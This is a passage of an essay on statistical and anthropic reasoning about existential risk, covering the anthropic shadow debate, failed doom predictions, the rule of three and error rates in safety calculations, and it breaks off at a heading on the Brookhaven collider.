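Thomas calls the omission a form of base-rate neglect, the habit of judging a hypothesis by one new piece of evidence while ignoring how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. A negative medical test is strong evidence against a disease, for instance, but if the disease was almost certain before the test, it may still be likely afterward.

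The inhabitants of the one high-rate planet in the table will trust their mild record and underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. But people on 39 other planets have the same record and are right to trust it, and nobody can tell from the record alone which kind of planet they live on. Multiplying the observed frequency by 5.5 would correct the estimate on one planet but make people on the other 39 overestimate the danger.

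The same reasoning covers events that always kill everyone. If the annual chance of such an event were 1 in 100, a planet would have about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 years. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 90%. So 1,000 years of survival favours the lower figure by about 21,000 to one, although Ćirković and colleagues would give such a record no weight. Thomas compares the record to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The observed frequency of heads is zero, which is probably a little below the true chance of heads, but that underestimate has nothing to do with anyone's survival.

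### The fishing net, the barking dog and the Martian

Much of the anthropic shadow's appeal comes from analogies. If Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes, she will catch only fish longer than six inches, so she can learn little about smaller ones from her catch. Similarly, it seems that we could only have observed a past without eruptions fatal to humanity.

Thomas answers that it matters why the net has big holes. Suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. In the original story, her catch is therefore uninformative because the size of the holes has no connection with the fish, not because she could not have got different evidence. But our existence is connected to the eruption rate, because people are more likely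 to exist this late in Earth's history if eruptions are rare.

Thomas makes a similar point about survivorship bias. David finds ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and observes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he went looking for centenarians and would probably have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence. The survivors-only percentages in the table would suit an outsider who, like David, looked only for survivors. This outsider would toss a coin to choose between the two groups of planets and then visit a surviving planet in the chosen group, so they would find survivors whichever group they chose.

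Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time to show that we are not in David's position. Jacob wants to know how often a coin lands heads, so he flips it many times and counts. His dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads, but she happens to stay silent throughout. Her silence is more likely if there are few heads, but once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from it. If Gemma stays quiet after each head with probability q, she stays quiet through k heads with probability q^k, whatever the coin's bias. Jacob can therefore ignore her silence and use the observed frequency of heads.

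The table has the same structure, with heads corresponding to eruptions and barking to a fatal eruption. If all eruptions were harmless, about 10 planets with the high rate and 386 with the low rate would have exactly one eruption in their records, and the ratio would still be 39 to one. Once somebody has counted the eruptions, how deadly they are doesn't affect the ratio.

But we would not exist after a fatal eruption, whereas Jacob would still exist if the dog had barked. So Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on a Mars with no risk of extinction and studies Earth. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but she finds that it survived a certain number of eruptions, and she estimates the rate from their frequency, as Jacob did with his coin. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows about its geology and history. Both know that Jack and Jill exist and which planet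 each lives on. The only important difference is that Jack also knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes, so they should agree on the rate.

If this is right, it is a mistake to correct the historical record for a bias that does not exist, and trusting the record is not an error. People could make the same mistake about Jacob's coin, so it is not strictly specific to existential risk. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) makes the compatible argument that anthropic reasoning in general applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection and has no special tie to observers.

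### Self-locating evidence and the doomsday argument

The comparison between Jacob and Jill assumes it doesn't matter that an eruption on Earth affects how many people will ever live, while Jacob's coin does not. Many philosophers would dispute that assumption, and some theories of self-locating evidence (information about who, where or when one is) make the difference relevant.

Suppose you know that the world contains either 10 people or 100, and you have forgotten which of them you are. You then learn that you are Jacob. You had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the smaller world and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one, so learning your name favours the smaller world by ten to one. This follows from the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. The rival self-indication assumption is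 that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Here it would favour the larger world by ten to one, exactly cancelling the effect of learning your name.

The doomsday argument applies the self-sampling assumption to the whole human race. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put the number of humans born so far at roughly 50 billion. Suppose the final total will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion. A random human has a 1 in 100 billion chance of occupying your place in the birth order if the total is small, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance if it is large. Your place therefore favours the small total, and an early end, by 1,000 to one. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%.

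The self-indication assumption cancels this factor too, but it also implies that a philosopher who has made no observations should be nearly certain that the universe contains a vast number of observers. Brewer and colleagues reject that implication and keep a mild version of the doomsday effect.

Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, traces the disagreement to how we imagine observers being selected. Suppose a prison has one block with two cells and another with six, and each cell holds one prisoner. If you are a prisoner and learn that your cell is number 2, you are equally likely to be in either block, since each has exactly one cell with that number. Now suppose there are two urns, one with two numbered balls and the other with six. If someone picks an urn at random, then a ball from it, and the ball is number 2, the probability that it came from the small urn is 3/4. Garisto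 holds that the doomsday argument works only if observers are selected like the balls, and finds the assumptions this requires somewhat unreasonable.

Thomas takes neither side. Thomas argues that in ordinary situations people should match their degree of belief to the known chance, so they should give a fair coin a 50% probability of heads whether or not the result affects the size of the future population. Thomas regards what somebody with no idea of their own identity should believe as a much stranger question, and thinks we should not have to answer it before estimating volcanic risk. I find that reasonable as a working policy, though a committed believer in the self-sampling assumption has no reason to accept it.

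### Replies to Thomas, and the case of many planets

Toby Crisford argued for cancellation before Thomas did, in the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an imaginary catastrophe that changes the colour of the sky and leaves everyone alive to notice. Rose (2024) then opened a discussion of Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the same title, and several participants tested the argument with worked cases.

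Will Howard objected that the selection effect should still change people's decisions. In Howard's game, a player draws balls from a jar and loses at once if one is red. Players who last long enough can choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of losing. Everyone who reaches the choice has seen only green balls and so will think the jar is safe, however many red balls it contains. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game, and a simple example shows why. Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls, another 1,000 have jars with 1%, and the choice comes after 20 draws. About 12 players from the dangerous group and 818 from the safe group get that far. Another draw is a bad idea for the 12, but across all 830 players it carries an average risk of only about 1.3%, far below the 10% risk of the alternative.

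Another participant, Trammell, checked whether the result depends on a particular theory of self-locating evidence. In Trammell's simplest case, the world lasts at most two years, and the chance of extinction after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with both equally likely at the start. Under both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumption, a person alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. If a third year is possible, the self-sampling assumption gives 40%, because the doomsday effect raises the figure slightly. An extreme anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%.

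Lukas Finnveden pointed out that other planets complicate the calculation. With two planets that share the same unknown risk, the self-sampling assumption gives about 38.5% in the two-year case, compared with 36% under the self-indication assumption. Trammell attributed this gap to the doomsday effect as well. Finnveden agreed, but added that a full shadow would probably appear if the reference class included only people at the same stage of their civilisation's history. Neither knew of anyone who had argued for such a narrow class.

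To apply this version to the eruption table, suppose that all 1,000 planets exist, that they share one unknown eruption rate, and that the reference class contains only people living after the tenth period. As long as at least one planet survives, everyone in the class lives on a surviving planet, whatever the rate. Survival is then no longer evidence about the rate, and the right comparison is among survivors only, where the probability of finding one eruption is 39% with the high rate and 9% with the low one.

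For most of Earth's history there were no people to exclude, though excluding them would be odd if there had been any. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defend the anthropic shadow on similar grounds, arguing that observers able to study the question appeared only about 50 years ago. Brewer and colleagues' method also leaves some room for the shadow. When they apply it to the abundance of life, our existence is evidence only against universes in which observers would be unlikely to arise anywhere. By the same formula, our existence would be evidence against frequent sterilising catastrophes only if they were likely to leave the whole universe without observers.

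So Thomas has not ruled out every form of the anthropic shadow, but the remaining one requires strong assumptions: the self-sampling assumption, an enormous number of other planets, and a catastrophe rate that is unknown but the same on all of them. If instead both kinds of planet in the table exist side by side, 39 out of every 40 with our record are safe, and we are probably on a safe one. Our record would then be a poor guide to how dangerous planets are in general, since half of them started out with the high rate, but still a good guide to how dangerous ours is.

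Turchin and co-authors also conclude that if Earth has been lucky, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human disturbance could set it off. They call this anthropic fragility. They worry most that the climate could be closer than it looks to a tipping point into a hot, humid state that people could not survive. Thomas's analysis implies that survival alone gives no reason to think Earth has been lucky, but climate models might. Past stability would in any case be weak evidence about conditions Earth has never experienced.

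### What the date of Earth's formation reveals

Before the term "anthropic shadow" was coined, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to estimate the rate of sterilising catastrophes without relying on Earth's survival. They argued that nearly four billion years of life on Earth could not rule out catastrophes that sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years. At that rate, a region would have roughly a 1 in 10^174,000 chance of lasting four billion years, but in a large enough universe some regions would last that long, and only those would contain observers.

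Their alternative was to use the date at which Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, most regions of space would be sterile by then, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Let τ be the average time before a catastrophe destroys a region. The probability that a region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ), so the formation dates that observers find should follow the distribution

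f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. With τ equal to one billion years, a region would be 60 times as likely to be intact five billion years after the Big Bang as at 9.1 billion years. A planet as young as ours would then be a very unusual place for observers to find themselves. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion.

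The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the factor e^(−t/τ) in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, because an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If a hazard acts at a constant rate and only on existing planets, early-forming and late-forming planets have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years. Frequent catastrophes would reduce the number of observers on both by the same proportion, so we could not infer the rate from the date of Earth's formation. The factor makes sense only for a hazard that can also prevent planets from forming.

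Vacuum decay would be such a hazard. In this hypothetical event, space itself changes to a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes, and they use the formation date only for vacuum decay. For hazards that might turn a planet into a black hole or an exotic form of matter, they rely instead on the survival of the solar system's other planets for 4.6 billion years. That evidence is largely free of the selection effect, because life on Earth could probably have survived the loss of Neptune. The revision answers most of Kent's objection, though Kent also disputes the separate step from these natural rates to the safety of colliders.

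Thomas objects that the formation date is only part of the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom assume that observers evolved and ask only why their planet formed so late. But we also know that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The probability of that is e^(−13.7/τ), which falls below 5% if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. By Thomas's reasoning, the original limit of 2.5 billion years was too cautious. Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption and believes in a vast universe could still prefer Tegmark and Bostrom's limit. The philosophical dispute changes the limit here by less than a factor of two, and the annual risk is tiny either way.

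### How long humans have already lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the age of our species to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including those nobody has thought of. They assume a constant annual extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the probability of surviving that long would be about one in a million, and they treat any higher rate as practically excluded. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, the probability would be one in ten, so they consider the true rate likely to be lower. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second limit becomes 1 in 870,000.

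They then test whether a selection effect could have distorted these limits. A species can date its own fossils only after it has developed something like science, which may take a long time. If it does, every species that dates its fossils will find that it has existed for a long time, however dangerous its world is.

In their simplest model, the ability to make scientific observations has the same chance of arising every year. The selection effect is then small. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. The few species that develop science before they die out will nearly all do so within the first few thousand years, so they will look back on a much shorter past than ours. Even when science is extremely slow to arise, the limits change by less than a factor of two.

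The effect can be severe only if science takes a nearly fixed amount of time to develop. If it always took exactly 190,000 years, then under Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' adjusted formula only the last 10,000 years would count as evidence, and the limit would weaken from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300. They consider such a fixed timetable implausible. Advanced tools and artwork appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development evidently varied a great deal.

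Thomas argues that they did not need the correction even for the rigid timetable. Their adjusted formula assumes from the outset that humans survived long enough to become observers, and asks what the rest of the record adds. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. With all the evidence included, the likelihood of a rate μ is

F × e^(−μt)

where F is the probability that humans develop science within 200,000 years, provided they survive. F is the same for every value of μ, so it cannot favour one rate over another, and the original limits stand. Jill on Mars would reason in this way about the human species, and Thomas sees no reason for humans to reason differently.

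Other evidence gives similar results without depending on this argument. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 500,000 chance of going extinct each year, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. One estimate is that large supervolcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, more often than the limit allows for extinctions, but most such eruptions probably could not kill everyone. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the Toba eruption.

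These limits apply only to natural dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues contrast these with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the lower of those odds would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times their most conservative limit for natural causes. Our survival, even if counted as ordinary evidence, does little to settle whether such a figure is right, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years.

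## What failed predictions of doom show

A common reply to present-day warnings of human extinction is that the many past predictions of the end were all wrong, so this one is too. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a careful version of this case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Since the First World War, Landau-Taylor writes, the Western public has feared bombers, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI, and it usually loses interest in a fear after 20 or 30 years. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology might destroy civilisation some day, but argues that people want such stories badly enough to overlook large gaps in the argument for them.

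### What the argument assumes

The simple version of the argument from failed predictions depends on three claims: people have often predicted the end of the world, all those predictions were wrong, and today's predictions share whatever made the earlier ones wrong.

Whether the many past predictions of doom were all wrong depends on which ones count. Every forecast of human extinction that has come due was wrong, but nobody would have survived to see a correct one. Some forecasts of disasters that leave survivors came true, such as the widespread expectation in the 1930s of another world war. A forecast that gave a disaster a 10% chance is also not wrong just because the disaster did not happen, since most events given that chance should not happen.

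The claim about resemblance matters most. Past failed predictions don't count against a new one just because they share its conclusion or its tone, such as an echo of religious prophecy. If one person predicts a flood from a dream and another predicts the same flood from a river gauge, the dreamer's past failures are no evidence against the forecast based on the gauge.

Even if all three claims are true, they show only that the new warning is weak evidence. The probability of the disaster then depends on the other evidence, and it need not be close to zero.

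### The predictor, the method and the hazard

A failed prediction of doom can count against the person who made it, the method they used or the claim that the danger is real, but it rarely counts equally against all three.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He also claimed that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) puts all famine deaths from the 1860s to 2016 at 128 million, so Ehrlich expected more people to starve in one decade than died in famines over that century and a half. Famines commonly killed more than 10 million people per decade until the 1960s, but the toll has since fallen to between one and two million, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than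 they did in the past*.

The failed famine prediction is strong evidence against Ehrlich as a forecaster, because it was confident and had a date. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* adds that he made his forecasts more dire in the early 1970s, while new crop varieties were already raising harvests. The failure also counts against the method of projecting population growth while assuming that food production cannot keep up, whoever uses it. The evidence about famine is more mixed. Our World in Data credits higher yields, better transport and trade for much of the decline in famine, and attributes most modern famines to war and abuses of power. Those are good reasons to expect fewer famines from population growth, but they give little reassurance that people would have enough food after a war that ruined harvests on several continents.

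Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, that war killed about 7% of Europe's population, a similar share to the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century. New weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Baldwin had badly overestimated the bombers of the day, but the danger was growing, and 13 years after his speech a single aircraft could destroy a city.

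Some entries on lists of failed dooms were never sincere forecasts. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2020 the curve implied more than 26 billion people, when there were fewer than eight billion. But Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the extrapolation and used it to draw attention to population growth, so its failure does not show that he sincerely predicted doom and was wrong.

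None of the three seriously forecast human extinction. Most of the world's 3.5 billion people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, and historians would have recorded that he was right. Correct predictions would have been just as visible as failed ones, so the failures are fair evidence about how well people foresee large disasters.

### Why survivors find only failures

If a forecast of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to look it up. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from this effect, called the anthropic shadow, that the failed forecasts should not reassure us, because people who predict doom may be good at it.

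It is true that the record would contain only failures either way, but it does not follow that the record is worthless. Imagine 1,000 worlds, each with a prophet who announces that everyone will die this year and has a 90% chance of being right. Another 1,000 worlds have prophets who make the same announcement and are always wrong. A year later, people are still alive on about 100 worlds of the first kind and on all 1,000 of the second. Every surviving world has the same record, of one prediction and one failure. Yet ten out of 11 of them have a useless prophet, so survivors who began evenly split should now be 91% confident that theirs is useless. (This treats survival as ordinary evidence, as Thomas argues we should.)

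Now suppose that the first group of prophets correctly announce only a 1% chance of extinction. About 990 of their worlds survive, against 1,000 of the others, so the survivors learn almost nothing about which kind of prophet they have. Counting hits and misses is therefore a poor way to judge people who forecast extinction, since no one alive has ever forecast it and had a hit. The probabilities they gave are much more informative.

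### What five quiet decades can rule out

Suppose that in 1976 three forecasters gave different figures for the risk of an existential catastrophe per decade: 50%, 10% and 0.1%. If the risk p is the same in every decade, the probability of five decades without a catastrophe is (1 − p)⁵. An observer who at first found the three figures equally credible should update as follows:

| Risk per decade | Probability of five quiet decades | Confidence in 1976 | Confidence in 2026 |
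|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 33.3% | 61.5% |

The quiet decades favour the lowest figure over the highest by about 32 to one, which is enough for most purposes to reject confident predictions of doom. They favour 0.1% over 10% by only 1.7 to one, even though the 10% forecast implies a 65% chance of catastrophe within a century and the 0.1% forecast implies a 1% chance. It would take about 29 quiet decades for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

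Mistaken confidence in doom is one of the few errors about existential risk that time alone can correct. Underestimates of the risk can persist or even grow firmer. If the true risk is 10% and people believe it is 0.1%, decades without a catastrophe will make them slightly more confident in their mistake.

When a feared catastrophe doesn't happen, that can be only weak evidence about which forecast of it was better. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several forecasts from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave this a 16% chance within 12 months, and a forecast from Good Judgment the following month gave 5%. Russia did not use one, which favours the lower forecast by 0.95 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of imminent global nuclear war at 17%, while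 Samotsvety gave 1.6% for a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year. If these are treated as forecasts of the same event, someone who began evenly split between them should now favour Samotsvety by only 54% to 46%, even though the two figures differ tenfold.

The long peace among the great powers since the Second World War may well have real causes, but its length alone does not establish that large wars have become less likely, though people are tempted to think it does. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated many histories in which the risk of a large war never changes. Most of them contained a peace at least as long and as calm as the one from 1940 to 2003. The same model gives a 43% chance, in any 100 years, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

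### The rule of three

Statisticians have a quick way to work out how high a risk could be when an event has never occurred. If it has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3 / n

because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The statistician James Hanley helped to popularise this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a single death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

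Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as a trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on a constant annual risk of nuclear catastrophe is 3/81, or about 3.7%. That limit is very weak, because a risk of 3.7% per year would make a catastrophe about 98% likely within a century. A risk of 10% per decade, or about 1% per year, is well below the limit.

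But 3.7% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. Lower rates fit 81 years without nuclear war better, and a rate of zero fits best. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit out of caution may produce bad results in later calculations. It recommends starting from a prior probability that includes everything known about the event, then reporting the whole range of estimates that remains. For nuclear war, this would mean considering false alarms, crises and missile launch procedures, along with the disagreement about them.

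We can use the same arithmetic to work out how long to wait before announcing that a danger has receded. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends waiting three times the average interval between events, since a gap that long would occur only about 5% of the time if the risk had not changed. For wars on the scale of the two world wars, it suggests waiting 300 years.

All this assumes that the risk is constant. The 81 years include the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and few of them, so the average risk could be well below the risk in the worst years. It could also be above today's risk, if governments have become more careful.

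### Coffee, drug doses and elections

A popular argument is that AI will be fine because people once warned against coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. In his essay *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out why intelligent people find this persuasive.

Alexander considers several ways to read the argument. It could be a counterexample, but one false alarm refutes only the view that warnings always come true, which hardly anybody holds. It could be a reminder that people often worry about nothing. But people have also ignored good warnings, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown false alarms to be more common. Or it could be a small piece of evidence, but its value then depends on how the speaker found it. A person who looks for a false alarm will find one whether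 false alarms make up a tenth of all warnings or nine tenths. A warning drawn at random from a complete list would be better evidence, though still weak.

Alexander admits that people who worry about AI sometimes reason in the same way. They point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and they suggest that sceptics about superintelligent AI may be just as wrong. Rutherford's mistake is no better as evidence than a single failed prediction of doom.

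algon33, in *the doomers were right*, attacks the factual premise instead and argues that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. Even coffee is a doubtful example. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise revolutions in them.

The argument is strongest as a claim about trust. Most people can't check the technical case for a danger, so they have to decide how far to rely on those who warn of it. A record of false alarms from similar experts is relevant to that decision, especially if the experts gain money or attention when the public believes them. This is close to Landau-Taylor's position, and it is reasonable within limits. It gives people a reason to discount a warning they are taking on authority, but not to ignore an argument they can examine. It also still requires a fair sample of past warnings.

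Choosing that sample is hard. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, considers using "things people argue could cause extinction" as a benchmark for AI, with probabilities from the Global Challenges Foundation. The arithmetic mean of those probabilities is about 0.0054% and the geometric mean about 0.00037%, so the choice of average changes the benchmark about 15-fold. Freitas Groff also points out that an AI system able to act towards goals may do more damage than an accident would, which is a reason to doubt the comparison. The benchmark itself consists of other people's estimates, whose accuracy is just as unknown.

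In a later essay, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander discusses people who repeat the same warning. A doctor tells a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient then stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because each warning was only that a higher dose might be unsafe. Alexander thinks warnings about successive AI systems are similar because each system is more capable than the last, so the harmlessness of earlier ones does little to discredit a warning about the next.

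Without limits, this defence could excuse any alarmist. Alexander contrasts the doctor with a commentator who declares before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so repeated failed predictions should count against the commentator. How much they count depends on the probability the commentator gave. Suppose the commentator says 90% per term, you would say one in ten million, and you initially think each of you is equally likely to be right. Your combined estimate is 45%, and three uneventful terms should reduce it to 0.09%. If the commentator had said 2%, the same three terms would have lowered your confidence in that figure only from 50% to 48.5%.

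So a person who repeatedly issues warnings needs a reason, independent of the warnings, to think the danger is rising. AI systems' growing capabilities are part of such a reason, because they make large-scale harm more feasible. Whether they also make human extinction more likely depends on how well people can control the systems, and the two sides disagree about that.

### When a warning prevents the disaster

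In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the layer has begun to recover. Somebody who knew only that the ozone layer still exists might count this warning as a failed prediction, like Ehrlich's famines. Landau-Taylor's essay comes close to doing this by treating pollution in general as a doom that never arrived, although Landau-Taylor also credits the replacement of CFCs and the clean-up measures that most wealthy countries made compulsory.

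A little algebra shows how precautions hide the truth of a warning. Let h be the probability of disaster if nobody acts, and e the fraction of that risk that the precautions remove. Then

P(no disaster) = 1 − h(1 − e)

If a warning is correct and h = 0.9, disaster has a 90% chance of happening when nobody acts. The chance of escape is then 10%, compared with 100% if the warning was baseless, so a quiet outcome favours "baseless" by ten to one. If people take precautions that remove 95% of the risk, the chance of escape rises to 95.5%, and the same outcome favours "baseless" by only 1.05 to one. A quiet outcome therefore reveals less about whether the warning was correct when the precautions are more effective.

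It helps to compare people who took precautions with people who did not. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that the change from 99 to 00 would cause widespread failures. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures occurred. But many small businesses did little to prepare, and most of them had no trouble either. That suggests the warnings were exaggerated, although software suppliers may have fixed the problem for those businesses through routine updates.

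Scientists could not compare Earth with a planet that kept using CFCs, but they could confirm the warning by studying how the damage occurs. They reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, before the restrictions, and measurements in the air there linked it to chlorine from CFCs. Partial damage like this can vindicate a warning without the full disaster, provided the damage appears while the disaster can still be prevented.

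The prevention problem also gives bad forecasters an excuse, because they can always say that their warning prevented the disaster. This claim is credible only if the forecast was about what would happen without action, people then acted, and there is evidence besides the absence of the disaster that the action made a difference. Ehrlich cannot use this excuse. More productive crops did help prevent the famines, but he had predicted that nothing could prevent the death rate from rising.

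A forecaster who expected a nuclear war by now is in a stronger position, since governments did sign treaties and install hotlines. It is much harder to establish whether those measures prevented a war, just as nobody can say how much of the peace was due to luck. The absence of war therefore neither refutes the forecast nor supports it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint that some arguments for AI catastrophe offer no testable theory. Forecasters can answer this complaint by stating in advance which precautions would change their estimate, and what early signs they expect to see if nobody takes them.

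## When a safety calculation is less reliable than its result

Scientists sometimes have to judge whether an experiment could destroy the world, and they may put the probability as low as one in a billion. But scientists make mistakes much more often than once in a billion arguments. A decision-maker who accepts the reported figure without allowing for such a mistake may badly underestimate the danger.

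### The formula for argument failure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they assume their argument is sound. A decision-maker needs the overall probability, which also accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed.

Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

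P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and puts that at one in 1,000 too. The formula gives:

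P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the experts conclude that a catastrophe is impossible, so that P(X|A) is zero, P(X) can still be above zero because their argument may be wrong.

This correction matters only when the probability is very small and the stakes are high. Adding one in a million to a reported 10% risk makes no important difference, and few people would worry about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

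Ord and colleagues roughly estimate how often arguments fail by looking at retractions of biomedical papers. Journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate could be higher. But more people check a safety report on a famous experiment than check an average paper.

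### Errors of calculation, model and theory

An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its theory. To predict whether an asteroid will hit Earth, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. They then build a model, deciding for example whether to include the pull of other planets, and finally they calculate the asteroid's path. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

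P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A theory can be adequate without being exactly true. Newton's theory of gravity is good enough for most asteroids, although Einstein's is more accurate.

Calculation errors are common even when people have strong reasons to avoid them. Ord and colleagues estimate from several studies that hospital staff get drug doses wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Some mistakes appear only in extreme conditions. For nine years, a search routine in the programming language Java contained a bug that showed up only in searches of very long lists.

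The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of model failure. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15. Their model omitted the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat. The legal scholar Eric Johnson writes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that the next bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, produced three times its predicted yield because of the same assumptions.

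Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed partly because of missing theory. In the 19th century, Kelvin calculated how long a molten planet would take to cool to its present state, and got 20 to 40 million years. The Earth is more than 100 times older. Kelvin could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity. But the error doesn't divide cleanly between theory and model, because Kelvin also assumed that heat moved through a solid Earth only by conduction. John Perry, a former assistant, objected in 1895 that slow movement of material inside the planet would allow a much greater age, so a critic could find part of the mistake using the physics of the time.

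### The Brookhaven collider

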